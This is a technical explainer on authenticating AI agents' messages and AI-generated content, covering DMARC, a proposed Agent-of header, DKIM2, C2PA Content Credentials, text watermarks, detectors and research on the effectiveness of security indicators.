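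RFC 9989, the specification by Herr and Levine, is on the standards track of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards. In May 2026 it replaced the 2015 version, an informational document from outside the IETF.

The main technical change is in how a receiver finds an organisational domain. Two unrelated British companies can both have domain names ending in .co.uk, so the receiver must find where the shared suffix ends and the organisation's own name begins. Receivers used to consult a public list of suffixes. Now they look for DMARC records in the DNS, starting with the full name and removing parts from the left. For mail.brightmill.example, a receiver checks that name, then brightmill.example, then example. The shortest name with a record is normally the organisational domain, although the operator of a shared suffix can flag its own record so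 that receivers use the name one level below it instead.

While some receivers still use the old method, two receivers may reach different results for the same message. A domain owner can avoid this by publishing a record for every domain that appears in its From lines and requiring strict alignment.

The revision also dropped a setting that applied a policy to a percentage of messages, replacing it with a simple test mode. It added a policy for subdomains that don't exist and moved the rules for reports into separate documents. It explicitly says that domains whose users send ordinary personal mail should not publish a "reject" policy, because of the damage to mailing lists.

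### A header that names the responsible person

DMARC can tell the supplier that a message came from Brightmill, but not that an agent sent it or that Maria answers for the agent. Two Google employees proposed a way to add both facts in June 2026. Chuang and Gustafsson (2026), in *Agent Attribution Header Fields*, define two header fields that a sender can attach to an email. The simpler one, Agent-of, gives the address of the human responsible for the agent:

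```
From: Scheduling agent <scheduler@brightmill.example>
Agent-of: maria@brightmill.example
```

A sender can list several people or give a shared address for a team. When one agent creates another, the draft recommends passing the responsible person's details to the new agent.

The other field, Agent-attribution, holds encoded structured data for software to read and can describe more complicated relationships of responsibility and delegation. Chuang and Gustafsson have not yet defined the entries and expect a public registry to list them, so different companies' systems do not yet have a standard set to use. Either field is enough to declare that an agent sent the message. If a message has both, the receiver should combine the names of the people listed in them.

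Receivers that use these fields must make two checks. First, they must confirm that the message has a valid DKIM signature covering the field, so that nobody can add an Agent-of line after the message leaves Brightmill. Second, before relying on the responsible person's address, they must confirm that the address's domain is in relaxed alignment with the domain of a valid signature. An SPF pass can't replace either check, even though it can be enough for DMARC.

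The draft recommends that senders sign the fields but doesn't require it. However, a receiver that follows the rules will ignore an unsigned field, so senders have to sign the fields for them to have any effect. A company that already uses DKIM may have to change its settings to include them, because each signer chooses which header fields to cover.

Chuang and Gustafsson state that the header's presence does not imply trustworthiness. The header is "simply a claim by the sender" that an agent created the email and about who is responsible, and receivers must judge how useful that information is. Even a fully checked Agent-of line shows only that someone with Brightmill's signing key vouched for a statement naming Maria. If a colleague set up the agent under her name, she may not know it exists.

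The proposal is at an early stage. The June 19 draft is version 00, did not come from an IETF working group, and is intended for experimental status. It expires on December 21, 2026, so anyone planning to build on it should check for a newer version. Proposals from outside a working group can still succeed, as DMARC did when it reached the standards track eleven years after its independent 2015 version.

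### Maria's agent, an outsider and a lookalike

The table shows how the rules treat five messages to the supplier, assuming that every domain has a DMARC record and that each sender uses the same domain for MAIL FROM and the signature.

| Case | From line | Signing domain | Agent-of | DMARC | Is the responsible person's address aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's agent | scheduler@brightmill.example | brightmill.example | maria@brightmill.example | Pass | Yes |
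| Outsider posing as Maria | maria@brightmill.example | quickpost.example | None | Fail | – |
| Outsider posing as her agent | scheduler@quickpost.example | quickpost.example | maria@brightmill.example | Pass | No |
| Lookalike domain | scheduler@bright-mill.example | bright-mill.example | maria@bright-mill.example | Pass | Yes |
| Agent on a hosting service | scheduler@agenthost.example | agenthost.example | maria@brightmill.example | Pass | No |

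Maria's agent passes both tests, so the supplier's mail system can treat Brightmill as the source and show Maria as the person Brightmill names. The supplier has to decide separately what the agent may change.

When the outsider writes Maria's address in the From line, DMARC fails. The message may reach the supplier anyway if Brightmill's policy is "none", and the supplier's mail program may not show the failure clearly.

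If the outsider poses as Maria's agent instead, DMARC doesn't detect the deception, because quickpost.example really is the outsider's domain. The Agent-of line is false, and the draft's alignment rule detects this because the signature's domain, quickpost.example, doesn't match the domain of Maria's address. The receiver can still accept the signed claim that an agent sent the message, but it must not name Maria as the person responsible.

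The lookalike passes every check because the outsider has registered bright-mill.example, with a hyphen, and so controls its DNS records and keys. The message really does come from the domain it names, but the supplier may not notice the hyphen. Herr and Levine place visually similar domains and misleading display names, such as "Maria, Brightmill" in front of an unrelated address, outside DMARC's scope.

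The supplier can limit the harm by keeping an exact list of the domains it does business with. If its calendar accepts changes only from brightmill.example, then bright-mill.example is an unknown sender, even if its messages pass authentication. The supplier would need to add new partners through a separate channel, such as a phone call to a number it already has. Otherwise, the outsider could ask to be added.

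### When another company hosts the agent

Many businesses will rent agents instead of running their own. Suppose Brightmill's agent runs on a service that sends from agenthost.example and names Maria in the Agent-of line. DMARC passes for the host's domain, but Maria's address isn't aligned with the host's signature. The supplier's server gets the same results when the outsider poses as her agent, so it can't tell an honest host from an impostor by these checks alone.

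The server can't look up whether Brightmill approved the host either. Herr and Levine note that a domain owner has no generally accepted way to publish a list of outside domains that may sign on its behalf. The Agent-attribution field doesn't solve this, because the people it names have to pass the same alignment check.

Brightmill could instead let the host sign as brightmill.example. The host creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. Brightmill then publishes the public key in its DNS records, or a pointer to a record that the host maintains. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), a draft successor to DKIM, describes both methods. The drawback is that the host can then send authenticated mail from any Brightmill address, including the chief executive's.

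Another option is to give the host a subdomain, such as agents.brightmill.example. This is common practice, but it has the same drawback under relaxed alignment. Herr and Levine warn that anyone who controls a subdomain's records can send mail that passes as the parent domain. Brightmill can prevent this by requiring strict alignment for both SPF and DKIM. The host can then send as scheduler@agents.brightmill.example but not as ceo@brightmill.example. Maria's address still passes the Agent-of check, because Chuang and Gustafsson specify relaxed alignment for that check. However, Brightmill's other mail would also have to align exactly, and the host could still name the wrong employee as the responsible person.

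Neither method works if Maria rents the agent privately and uses a webmail address, because she doesn't control the webmail provider's DNS records. The host could give her an address in its own domain that forwards to her inbox, and put that address in the Agent-of line. That address would pass the check and let the supplier reach her, but the supplier would have to rely on the host alone to identify her.

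### How forwarding breaks the checks

In all of these cases, the message goes straight from the sender to the supplier. If the supplier's office address forwards to another mailbox, a third party handles the message on the way. Liu and colleagues tested forwarding with accounts they created at 16 email providers and four mailing-list services, and found four forwarding methods.

| Method | Sender details the forwarder changes | Effect on the checks |
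|---|---|---|
| Plain forwarding | None | SPF often fails, because the forwarder isn't on the original sender's list |
| Copying the From address into MAIL FROM (Outlook and Freemail.hu) | MAIL FROM | SPF often fails for the same reason |
| Remailing | MAIL FROM, to an address in the forwarder's domain | SPF passes, but for a domain that is not aligned with the From line |
| Remailing with modification | MAIL FROM and the From line | SPF and DMARC pass, but the reader sees the forwarder as the sender |

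With any of the first three methods, DMARC can still pass if the DKIM signature is still valid, which it generally is when the forwarder doesn't change the content. But a mailing list that adds a tag to the subject line or a footer to the body changes what the sender signed, so the signature usually fails.

If the sender's domain has a "reject" policy, a failed check can affect people who did nothing wrong. Herr and Levine describe list members whose mail servers reject a forwarded message. The list software then treats their addresses as invalid and unsubscribes them. Mailing lists have responded by rewriting the From line, so bob@example.com might become an address at the list's own domain. Messages then pass DMARC, but the check no longer verifies that they came from Bob's domain.

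An honest Agent-of line has the same problem. If Maria's agent writes to a trade association's list and the list adds a footer, Brightmill's signature breaks and the receiver has to ignore the line. If the list then signs the whole message with its own key, the receiver can again use the claim that an agent sent it, on the list's authority, but still can't use Maria's address, because the address doesn't align with the list's domain.

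Forwarding can also make a false message look genuine. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Weak Links in Authentication Chains*, describe an attacker who sends a forged message to their own account at a respected provider and has the account forward it to the victim. The message arrives from the provider's servers, and the provider may even add a DKIM signature to the forgery. Shen and colleagues tested 14 spoofing attacks on 30 email services and 23 mail programs. Every service and program was vulnerable to some of the attacks, although 23 of the services rejected mail that plainly failed the checks and the rest marked it as spam. The attacks worked because the sending server, the receiving server, the forwarder and the mail program each check something different, and a weak check by any one of them is enough for an attack to succeed.

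Liu and colleagues found a more far-reaching version. Many organisations host their email with a large provider and put that provider's servers on their SPF list. An attacker with an account at the same provider could sometimes forward a forged message through those servers, so that it arrived from an approved address. By combining such weaknesses, the researchers could spoof tens of thousands of popular domains, including state.gov and washingtonpost.com. Both teams reported their findings to the providers, who may have since closed these particular holes, but organisations still depend on other companies' servers.

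### What DKIM2 is meant to repair

The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was an earlier attempt to fix forwarding. It lets each forwarder record and sign the results of its checks, but it never came into wide use. *DKIM2* (Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang, 2025) adds that a forwarder using ARC can rewrite most of a message and still present it as the original, because the receiver can't see what changed.

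DKIM2 requires every system that alters a message to record how to undo the change. Suppose the trade association's list adds "[Members]" to the subject and a three-line footer to a twelve-line message from Maria's agent. The list attaches instructions, called a recipe, for restoring the old subject and keeping only lines 1 to 12 of the body, then adds its own signature. The supplier's server can verify the list's signature, follow the recipe, and verify Brightmill's signature on the reconstructed original.

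DKIM2 also addresses replay, in which someone resends one correctly signed message to many people. This works today because the signed part of an email doesn't have to show the intended recipient. An outsider with one genuine notice from Maria's agent could send it to every supplier in the country, and its Agent-of line would still be valid. DKIM2 signatures include the delivery addresses and the time, which makes such copies easier to detect.

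The current draft of DKIM2 (version 09, November 2026) signs almost every header field automatically. A sender would no longer have to remember to sign the Agent-of field, and a forwarder that removed it would have to record the removal. But the draft excludes fields whose names begin with "X-", so it would not protect a company's own "X-AI-Generated" header.

DKIM2 can show what a forwarder changed, but not whether the change was acceptable. The *Malicious Modification* thread on the IETF DKIM mailing list gives the example of someone who forwards a political party's email after replacing the donation links. The altered message would still verify, because the forwarder has signed it and recorded the changes. This improves on today's system, where the forwarder needn't leave any record, but the receiver still has to decide whether to trust the forwarder. The draft also lets a system declare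 that a previous version of the body can't be recovered. Security gateways that strip dangerous attachments may need this exception, but the receiver then has to trust the gateway without seeing what it removed.

Receivers often delete the results of earlier authentication checks. *DKIM2 Localized Header Fields* (Chuang, 2026) proposes a way to preserve them. The preserved results could help the supplier find out afterwards where a message was misdelivered or forged.

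### How many domains use DMARC

EasyDMARC (2026), a company that sells email security, found DMARC records on 937,931 of the top 1.8 million domains, or 52.1%, up from 47.7% in 2025. Only 411,935 of them had a policy of "quarantine" or "reject", which is 44% of the domains with a record and 23% of the whole sample.

In a separate count for the network research site RIPE Labs, Berezin found records on 458,467 domains, 46.9% of which enforced a policy on all their mail. In both counts, the owners of fewer than half of the domains with a record ask receivers to act on failures. Berezin also found that the enforcing share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days, though the number of enforcing domains could still have grown if most newcomers chose "none".

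Figures for DMARC adoption depend heavily on which domains a survey includes. DMARCguard's *DMARC Enforcement Gap* cites a study of 73.3 million domains in which only 14.9% had a DMARC record, presumably because so many registered domains are barely used. EasyDMARC's announcement, printed in Eagle Country's *New Report DMARC Adoption Surges but Most Domains Still Dont Enforce Protection*, reports that 95% of Fortune 500 companies have a record and more than 80% enforce one. A typical email is much more likely to authenticate than a typical domain is to have a strict policy. DMARCguard also lists a figure from the network company Cloudflare, which saw 89% of messages pass in early 2026.

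Requirements from powerful organisations have had a large effect on the adoption of email authentication. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a 2017 directive that gave US federal civilian agencies a year to adopt SPF, DKIM and DMARC and to move to a "reject" policy. DMARC adoption among these agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months. There is no comparable group of agencies that weren't under the directive, but such a fast rise is hard to explain without it.

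In 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to have a DMARC record. Berezin's adoption curve shows a clear jump at that point, but many of the domains left their policy at "none", the minimum that Google and Yahoo required.

### Applying this to chat and social platforms

A chat platform runs its own accounts, so unlike email, it can check every sender directly without depending on a stranger's server. But it can repeat email's original mistake if it checks one name and displays another. For example, an outside application might log in with its own key and choose "Maria" as the name shown beside its messages. The platform has authenticated the application, but readers see Maria's name. The platform should either display the name it checked or verify that the application is allowed to use Maria's.

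Even a correctly displayed account doesn't show who wrote the message. Maria's colleague in sales pastes four hundred AI-written notes into ordinary emails, and they all pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Similarly, an employee, an AI agent or someone with a stolen password can post from a company's verified social network account. The platform can accurately label a post "Posted from Brightmill's account", but it would need other evidence to label it "Written by a person at Brightmill".

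For the same reason, a platform shouldn't treat a missing AI header as a sign of a human sender. The sender's software might not support the header, a forwarder might have broken its signature, or the sender might simply have left it out to pass an agent off as human. Chuang and Gustafsson define no field for declaring that a person wrote a message, and a sender could falsify that declaration just as easily. A platform should therefore record messages as "declared agent" or "no declaration", and its rules for payments or account changes should protect readers equally well in both cases.

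The history of DMARC suggests that a large platform that wants agents to identify themselves should make identification a condition of delivery and specify the whole result it wants. If the platform only required every agent to have an Agent-of field, many of those fields would probably contain addresses that nobody reads. Also requiring that the address be aligned and that someone answer a test message would make empty compliance harder.

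Such a rule would also block messages from honest senders at first, including companies that rent their agents from a host. Herr and Levine advise domain owners who want to publish "reject" to spend at least a month on "none" and then an equally long period on "quarantine", while they check the reports for legitimate mail that is failing. A chat platform could likewise begin by logging the messages its rule would block, and give their senders time to fix their settings before it blocks anything.

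## Attaching provenance to the content

A check on the sender applies to only one delivery. If the supplier saves a picture from Maria's email and posts it in another company's chat, the picture appears under the supplier's name, without the email's DKIM signature. A provenance record attached to the picture itself could stay with it when someone reposts it.

The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that calls them Content Credentials. Its specification is now at version 2.4, and C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how to apply it to AI-made files.

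### How software signs a file's history

An image generator or editor that supports the standard builds a record in four steps.

1. It writes *assertions*, which are statements about the file, such as when and with what software someone made it. One assertion must contain a *hard binding*, usually a hash of the file. A hash is a short value computed from the file's bytes, and changing any of those bytes gives a different value.
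2. It lists the assertions in a *claim*.
3. It signs the claim with a private key.
4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a *manifest*, then embeds the manifest in the file or stores it separately.

A verifier checks the signature and the assertions, recomputes the file's hash, and compares it with the recorded one. The hash skips the part of the file that holds the manifest, because adding the manifest would otherwise invalidate the hash.

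Anyone can create a key and produce a valid signature, so the verifier also needs to know whose key it is. C2PA maintains a trust list of authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software products. Quinn (2025) describes the conformance programme behind the list, which checks that products follow the specification and meet security requirements. An outsider can still sign a false manifest with their own key, but the signature won't trace back to an authority on the list.

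These certificates identify tools. An earlier revision of the specification removed the fields that identified people, so a manifest may show that a particular image editor signed a file without showing who was using it.

The field that records AI generation is called digitalSourceType. It normally belongs to an action, such as creating or editing the file, and C2PA lists these values for it:

| Value | Meaning |
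|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A trained model made the content, without existing media as its main input |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | A generative model added to, corrected or enhanced existing content |
| compositeSynthetic | The content combines several elements, at least one of them AI-generated |
| humanEdits | A person made this change |

An optional AI-disclosure assertion can add the model's name and a level of human oversight, such as "prompt_guided". The oversight level describes how much a person took part in generating the content. It doesn't mean that anyone reviewed the result, so a channel shouldn't show it as a "reviewed by Maria" label.

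### A picture of a crushed crate

Suppose Maria asks an image generator for a picture of a crushed crate for a training slide about packing. The generator writes a manifest with a "created" action, the time, its own name and the value trainedAlgorithmicMedia. The manifest can also include her prompt. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data, so Maria might not want hers included if it named a customer.

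She then opens the picture in an editor that supports the standard and draws a red arrow on it. This changes the pixels, so the first hash no longer matches. The editor adds a second manifest, which refers to the first and records an "opened" action followed by an "edited" action with the value humanEdits. A program that reads only the newest manifest would find a human edit and miss the AI origin, so programs have to follow the reference back to the first manifest.

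Maria posts the picture in a chat she shares with the supplier. A month later a colleague finds it there and forwards it to the supplier's manager with the words "Your last delivery". How much the manager can learn about the picture depends on how much of its provenance record is left.

| What the manager's software finds | What the manager can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Valid manifests from listed signers, and a matching hash | Listed tools recorded that AI made the picture and a person edited it, and the signed content hasn't changed since | Who asked for the picture, who forwarded it and why |
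| A valid signature from an unlisted signer | Whoever holds that key signed this file | Whether the recorded history is true |
| A manifest whose hash doesn't match | The file changed after signing | Whether someone forged it or the chat service compressed it |
| No manifest | Nothing about the origin | Whether AI made it |

In the first case the manager can reject the picture as evidence of a bad delivery. Authenticating the colleague's account would not have given the manager grounds to do so. But the manifest doesn't show whether the colleague was lying or had mistaken the picture for a photograph. C2PA deliberately excludes such judgements from the specification. Its stated guiding principles limit validation to checking whether the assertions belong to the file, are correctly formed and haven't been tampered with.

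A trusted signature can also accompany a misleading picture. If someone uses a certified camera to photograph a screen showing the crushed crate, the camera can correctly record that it took a photograph. The specification mentions this "picture-of-picture" attack and has a code for a depth map that doesn't match the scene, but many files have no depth map. Editing software may also import a picture with no manifest and declare the picture's source type, so the verifier has to rely on that declaration.

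When software builds a new file from an old one, it may delete some of the assertions in the old manifest, such as a location, but it must record the deletion and may not remove the list of actions or the hard binding. Someone can still get around these rules by taking a screenshot, which leaves out the whole manifest.

If a picture loses its C2PA manifest, software can use a *soft binding* to search a repository for the original manifest. A soft binding is either an invisible watermark in the picture or a fingerprint computed from its visible features. The search works only if someone put the manifest in a repository that the verifier searches. A fingerprint can also match the wrong picture, because it isn't statistically unique.

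### How often platforms keep and show the record

The crate picture's history helps the manager only if the chat service preserves it or displays a label based on it. Most public tests so far have been of social networks, and the results are poor.

In October 2025 the news outlet Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best on images, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own generator but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools.

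Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second audit, from March 2026, that used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

Some of these failures began before the upload. Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, didn't appear to be adding Content Credentials to files from its meta.ai generator, which would leave platforms with no manifest to read. The upload device also affected the result. In separate testing, Indicator found that just saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many services rely on.

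Indicator's percentages measure only whether platforms display a label, not whether they keep the credential. The Washington Post checked both by uploading an AI video to eight social platforms. According to the AI Incident Database, all eight removed the provenance marker, and only YouTube added a warning, which it placed inside the clip's description. One clip can't establish a rate, but removal by all eight suggests that it was normal practice. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that platforms sometimes read the data for internal purposes without showing it to users.

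In a shared work channel, keeping the manifest in the file may matter more than showing an "AI" label. If the chat service reads the crate picture's manifest, shows the label and then strips the manifest from the file, the label disappears as soon as someone downloads and forwards the picture. A channel owner can check whether the service does this in an afternoon by posting a few signed pictures from a phone and a computer, downloading them from another account and running them through a verifier.

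### Why short text is harder

An image file has room for a provenance manifest, but a chat message such as "Could we move Thursday's call to three o'clock?" is 47 characters in a database and may never be stored as a file.

C2PA added support for plain text documents in version 2.3. Version 2.4 has three ways to attach a manifest to text. A web page can hold the manifest, or a link to it, in its header. Source code and other structured files can hold it in a comment. For text with neither a header nor comments, software converts the manifest into invisible characters and adds them at the end. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* implements these three methods.

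The invisible characters are Unicode variation selectors. Normally a selector follows a visible character and specifies which version of it to display, such as the plain or coloured form of an emoji. There are 256 selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, so each byte of the manifest becomes one selector. A 5,000-byte manifest would add 5,000 invisible characters to Maria's 47 visible ones. They would take up nearly 20,000 bytes in the usual text encoding, and the message would exceed many chat services' length limits. C2PA allows compressed manifests, but compression barely shrinks the signatures.

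The hash covers all the text except the invisible part. As docs.rs' *c2pa_unstructured_text* explains, the software first standardises how the text encodes its characters, so an accented letter stored in a different form does no harm. Ordinary handling of messages does more damage:

- If the supplier copies the question but not the invisible characters after it, the manifest is gone.
- If he pastes the whole message into a longer email, the manifest arrives but the hash no longer matches, because there are now other words around the original.
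- If he quotes two signed messages in one reply, the validator finds two manifests and reports an error.
- If he translates or retypes the question, no invisible characters carry over.

Encypher, which sells a signing service built on the method, says the characters persist through copy and paste. That can be true only if every program along the way preserves characters it doesn't display. Chat services that strip unusual characters for security would remove the manifest. According to docs.rs, the specification reserves this method for cases where no other kind of embedding is feasible.

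The people who maintain Unicode have objected as well. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, told the Unicode technical committee that the scheme uses valid characters in a non-conformant way. They suggest that the EU's requirement to mark generated text may have created the urgency behind the scheme. Two months later, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed that software show misplaced selectors as missing characters, often small boxes. They proposed this for security, because hidden characters can conceal instructions from the reader. Unicode revised its rules on variation sequences in the beta of version 18.0. If programs adopt the proposed display, a signed one-line message could appear with thousands of boxes after it.

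Important text is usually better put in a file. Brightmill could send its contract as a PDF, whose manifest can record that an AI wrote paragraphs 3 to 5 of the first section. The record then covers the passages the supplier's lawyer would want to check, and it can stay with the document when he forwards it.

### Watermarks in generated text

When no manifest survives, a channel might fall back on a watermark, an AI-writing detector or an unsigned declaration, which fail in different circumstances.

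| | Text watermark | AI-writing detector | Unsigned declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies or retypes the exact words | Survives | Can still run | Lost if it was outside the text |
| Someone translates or rewrites them | Mostly lost | Becomes less reliable | Usually lost |
| The message is one line | Too little evidence | Too little evidence | Works |
| A person wrote the message | Rare false alarms with a strict threshold | False alarms more likely | False only if someone declares it wrongly |

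A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words. In one common design, the generating software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the model's vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half before each new word. It then nudges the model towards green words. Someone with the key can later count them. If $G$ of $T$ words are green, the score is

$$z = \frac{2G - T}{\sqrt{T}},$$

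which measures how far the count exceeds the half that chance would produce, in standard deviations. Suppose the nudge makes three quarters of the words green. A 200-word email then has about 150 green words and a score of 7.1, which ordinary writing would reach less than once in a billion messages. A twelve-word reply has nine green words and a score of 1.7. Chance alone produces nine or more green words in 7.3% of twelve-word texts, so a tool that caught this reply would also flag about one human reply in fourteen.

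Short replies also leave the model little choice of words. It can phrase a paragraph about late deliveries in many ways, but if the answer is "Thursday", it can't switch to a different day that the watermark favors.

Retyping a text removes its manifest but not its watermark, because the watermark is a pattern in the words. But another model can rewrite the text without the watermark, and people who run an open model on their own computer can switch watermarking off. A positive result shows only that a particular company's model probably produced the wording.

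### Detectors and X's automatic tags

Many tools that companies call detectors look for marks that generators are built to add. TikTok's, for example, uses C2PA metadata and invisible watermarks. TikTok warns, according to EBU Spotlight, that signals may be weak if someone has stripped the metadata or degraded the watermark. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes 243 tests from August 2026. Only six of thirteen companies had a public detector, and only one of the six recognised all the images from its own company's generator.

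A detector of AI writing estimates whether a model wrote a text from its style, not from a mark in it, so it can wrongly flag people who have never used a model. OpenAI's early detector, released in January 2023, wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text in the company's own tests and caught only 26% of AI-written text. OpenAI called it very unreliable below 1,000 characters and withdrew it that July. Those figures are too old to describe today's detectors, but short text is still a problem for them. A channel owner therefore can't use a low false-positive rate on essays to predict how often the same tool will be wrong about chat messages.

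Even a low false-positive rate causes trouble when people send many messages. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human messages, and an employee writes 40 messages a day without AI. If the errors are independent, the employee has a 33% chance of at least one false flag each day and an 87% chance over a five-day week. Real errors would probably fall repeatedly on people whose ordinary style resembles a model's.

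X is trying automatic tags on a much larger channel. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that Michael O'Herlihy, the company's head of brand safety, showed example screens in New York on November 10, 2026. The labels would show whether and how AI helped make a post, and why X's system flagged it. Creators could dispute a label, and X hopes to use their feedback to train the system. O'Herlihy said X relies more on automated tagging because it is much faster. Hutchinson notes that false positives could annoy creators.

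An explanation is most useful when the creator can check it. A creator can confirm or refute "the file's metadata names an image generator," but "the style resembles AI" gives an honest person no way to prove they didn't use it. Disputes are also a risky source of training data because some will come from people X tagged wrongly and others from people who used AI and want the tag removed. X would need independent evidence to tell them apart.

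### Unsigned declarations

The simplest fallback is for the sender's software to declare AI use without signing anything. *AI Content Disclosure Header* (Abaris, 2025) proposed a field named AI-Disclosure that a web server would send with a page, so that browsers, bots and archives could tell whether the page contained AI-generated or AI-assisted content, and to what degree. Abaris last revised the draft in April 2025, and it has since expired without becoming a standard.

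A declaration like this takes almost no effort, works for a single word and doesn't require judging by writing style whether someone is an AI. An encrypted web connection can confirm which site sent it. But the site's owner can declare anything, and the field is lost when someone copies a paragraph from the page. A declaration may still be good enough inside one company, where the same team runs the agent and the channel. Brightmill could have its agents declare themselves to its own chat server and compare the declarations with the server's logs.

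### When to add provenance to sender authentication

Provenance is worth adding when someone other than the content's creator is likely to pass it on, its origin would affect what the reader does, and its file can keep the record. Otherwise, authenticating the sender and logging how the message arrived will usually achieve more.

The forwarded crate picture meets all three conditions. The manager knows which colleague sent it, but that colleague didn't make it, and a decision about a damaged delivery may depend on whether it is a real photograph. The contract is a good candidate too, because people will forward and file the PDF long after the original email is gone. C2PA signatures with trusted timestamps can still be verified after the signing certificate expires.

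Provenance is harder to attach to a statement that many people will quote, because quotation breaks a text manifest. Brightmill can publish the signed original at a permanent address and ask people to link to it. Readers can then compare a quotation with the original, although people who quote it don't have to include the link.

The one-line request to move Thursday's call doesn't need a manifest. The supplier receives it directly from the sender and wants to know whether that sender is Brightmill's agent and whether the agent may change the time. A manifest would identify the software that produced the sentence, which wouldn't establish either fact. If the agent attaches a photograph of the meeting-room door to the same message, the channel should authenticate the agent for the request and preserve the photograph's provenance record for whoever receives it next.

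## Displaying labels that people notice and attackers cannot copy

The supplier's mail system may have a record that Brightmill signed a message and that an AI drafted the attached contract. The supplier learns this only if his *client*, the program he reads messages in, displays it where he will look and in a form that a sender can't imitate. Banks, browser makers and email services have been trying to do this for over twenty years. Most have used *passive indicators*, such as badges, icons and coloured names, which appear without interrupting anyone. The alternative is an *active warning*, which interrupts the reader and requires a response.

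### Bank customers and the missing picture

In the 2000s, several American banks asked each customer to choose a picture, which the bank's site showed above the password box at every login. A fake site wouldn't normally have the picture, so the banks told customers not to enter their passwords if it was missing.

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) tested whether bank customers would still enter their passwords when a login page looked unsafe. They gave 67 customers of one bank simple online banking tasks and made each login look less safe than the one before. First they hid the browser's padlock and the "https" in its address bar, and all 63 participants with usable results entered their passwords anyway. Next they replaced the picture that the bank normally showed at login with a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature. Of the participants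 using their own accounts, 23 of 25 still entered their passwords. Finally, they showed a full-page browser warning that advised people to close the site. Of the participants using their own accounts, 14 of 22 did not log in, including the two who had already stopped when the picture disappeared.

Everyone met the three clues in the same order, so some people may already have been suspicious when they reached the full-page warning, and we can't tell exactly how much better it worked than the missing picture. The experiment also took place in a university building, and 91% of the participants were students, who may have felt safe there or obliged to finish. Some participants played a role with test accounts, and they behaved less securely than those whose own money was at stake, which is a reason to be careful with any security study that uses test accounts.

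Lee and Bauer (2014) addressed some of these criticisms in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking* by testing a larger and more varied group. Their 482 participants used a realistic but fictitious bank site from home, and most logged in five times over at least five days. At the last login, an "under maintenance" image replaced the picture. The site had told participants each time not to log in without their picture, but 73% entered their passwords. This was a better result than in 2007, but the accounts were not real, and a few participants wrote that they would have stopped at their own bank.

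Lee and Bauer also tried to make the picture harder to overlook. Of the participants assigned the ordinary version, 75% logged in when it was missing. The figure was 87% for a picture nine times as large, 74% for one that people had to click before logging in, and 57% for one that blinked. Only the figure for the blinking picture differed significantly from that for the ordinary one. But Lee and Bauer made eleven such comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and no variation had any effect, there was still a 43% chance of at least one significant result. A blinking picture that participants uploaded themselves and had to click did no better than one they only had to click.

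Few people in the ordinary group admitted to not looking at the picture before typing their passwords. Many had probably seen it often enough, but a missing picture protects customers only if they notice it is missing, remember what that means, doubt a plausible excuse and abandon the task. The supplier would have to do the same if authenticated email carried a green tick and a message arrived without one. An outsider posing as Maria could send such a message, and perhaps apologise in it for a fault in the verification system.

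### Chrome without company names

Browsers later displayed a company's legal name beside its web address, which was more informative than a picture. To get this label, a company had to pay for an Extended Validation certificate, which the issuer granted after checking the company's legal identity.

In January 2019, Google hid that name from 1% of the people using the standard release of its Chrome browser and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) analysed two weeks of data from millions of installations in each group. People submitted forms on 43.45% of visits to the certified sites when they could see the name and on 43.49% when they couldn't. Both groups were also about equally likely to let Chrome fill in their credit card details, and they stayed on the pages for about as long. Only one of the twenty most popular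 certified sites had significantly fewer visits from people who couldn't see the name, after correction for the number of comparisons.

People who could see the name opened the site information panel behind it on 0.25% of page loads, compared with 0.02% for people who couldn't, but they hardly used anything in the panel more often. Thompson and colleagues couldn't tell whether people were curious or had clicked by accident because the name was a large target.

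Nobody in this experiment was on a fake site, so carrying on was the right decision. The result shows that people did not rely on the name, and that a perfect copy of a site would lose few victims if the name were missing. It is weaker evidence about clumsy forgeries, where a missing name might have prompted a suspicious person to check the address. Chrome's data also wouldn't show subtler precautions, such as typing a throwaway password.

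Displaying the address more clearly didn't help either. The researchers showed 1,180 Americans a picture of a Google login page whose address belonged to tinyurl.com. They tested seven ways of displaying the address. When asked to identify the site, 85% answered Google. None of the new designs made people significantly less comfortable about logging in.

From these results and earlier research, Thompson and colleagues concluded that browsers should rely less on passive badges and more on active warnings. A badge that certifies good sites helps only when users notice that it is missing, so an attacker can defeat it by doing nothing. A full-page warning appears only when the browser has found a problem, and users must respond to it before continuing. Google had also redesigned its warnings about faulty certificates so that fewer people clicked past them, whereas redesigned badges had become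 more noticeable without helping people detect attacks.

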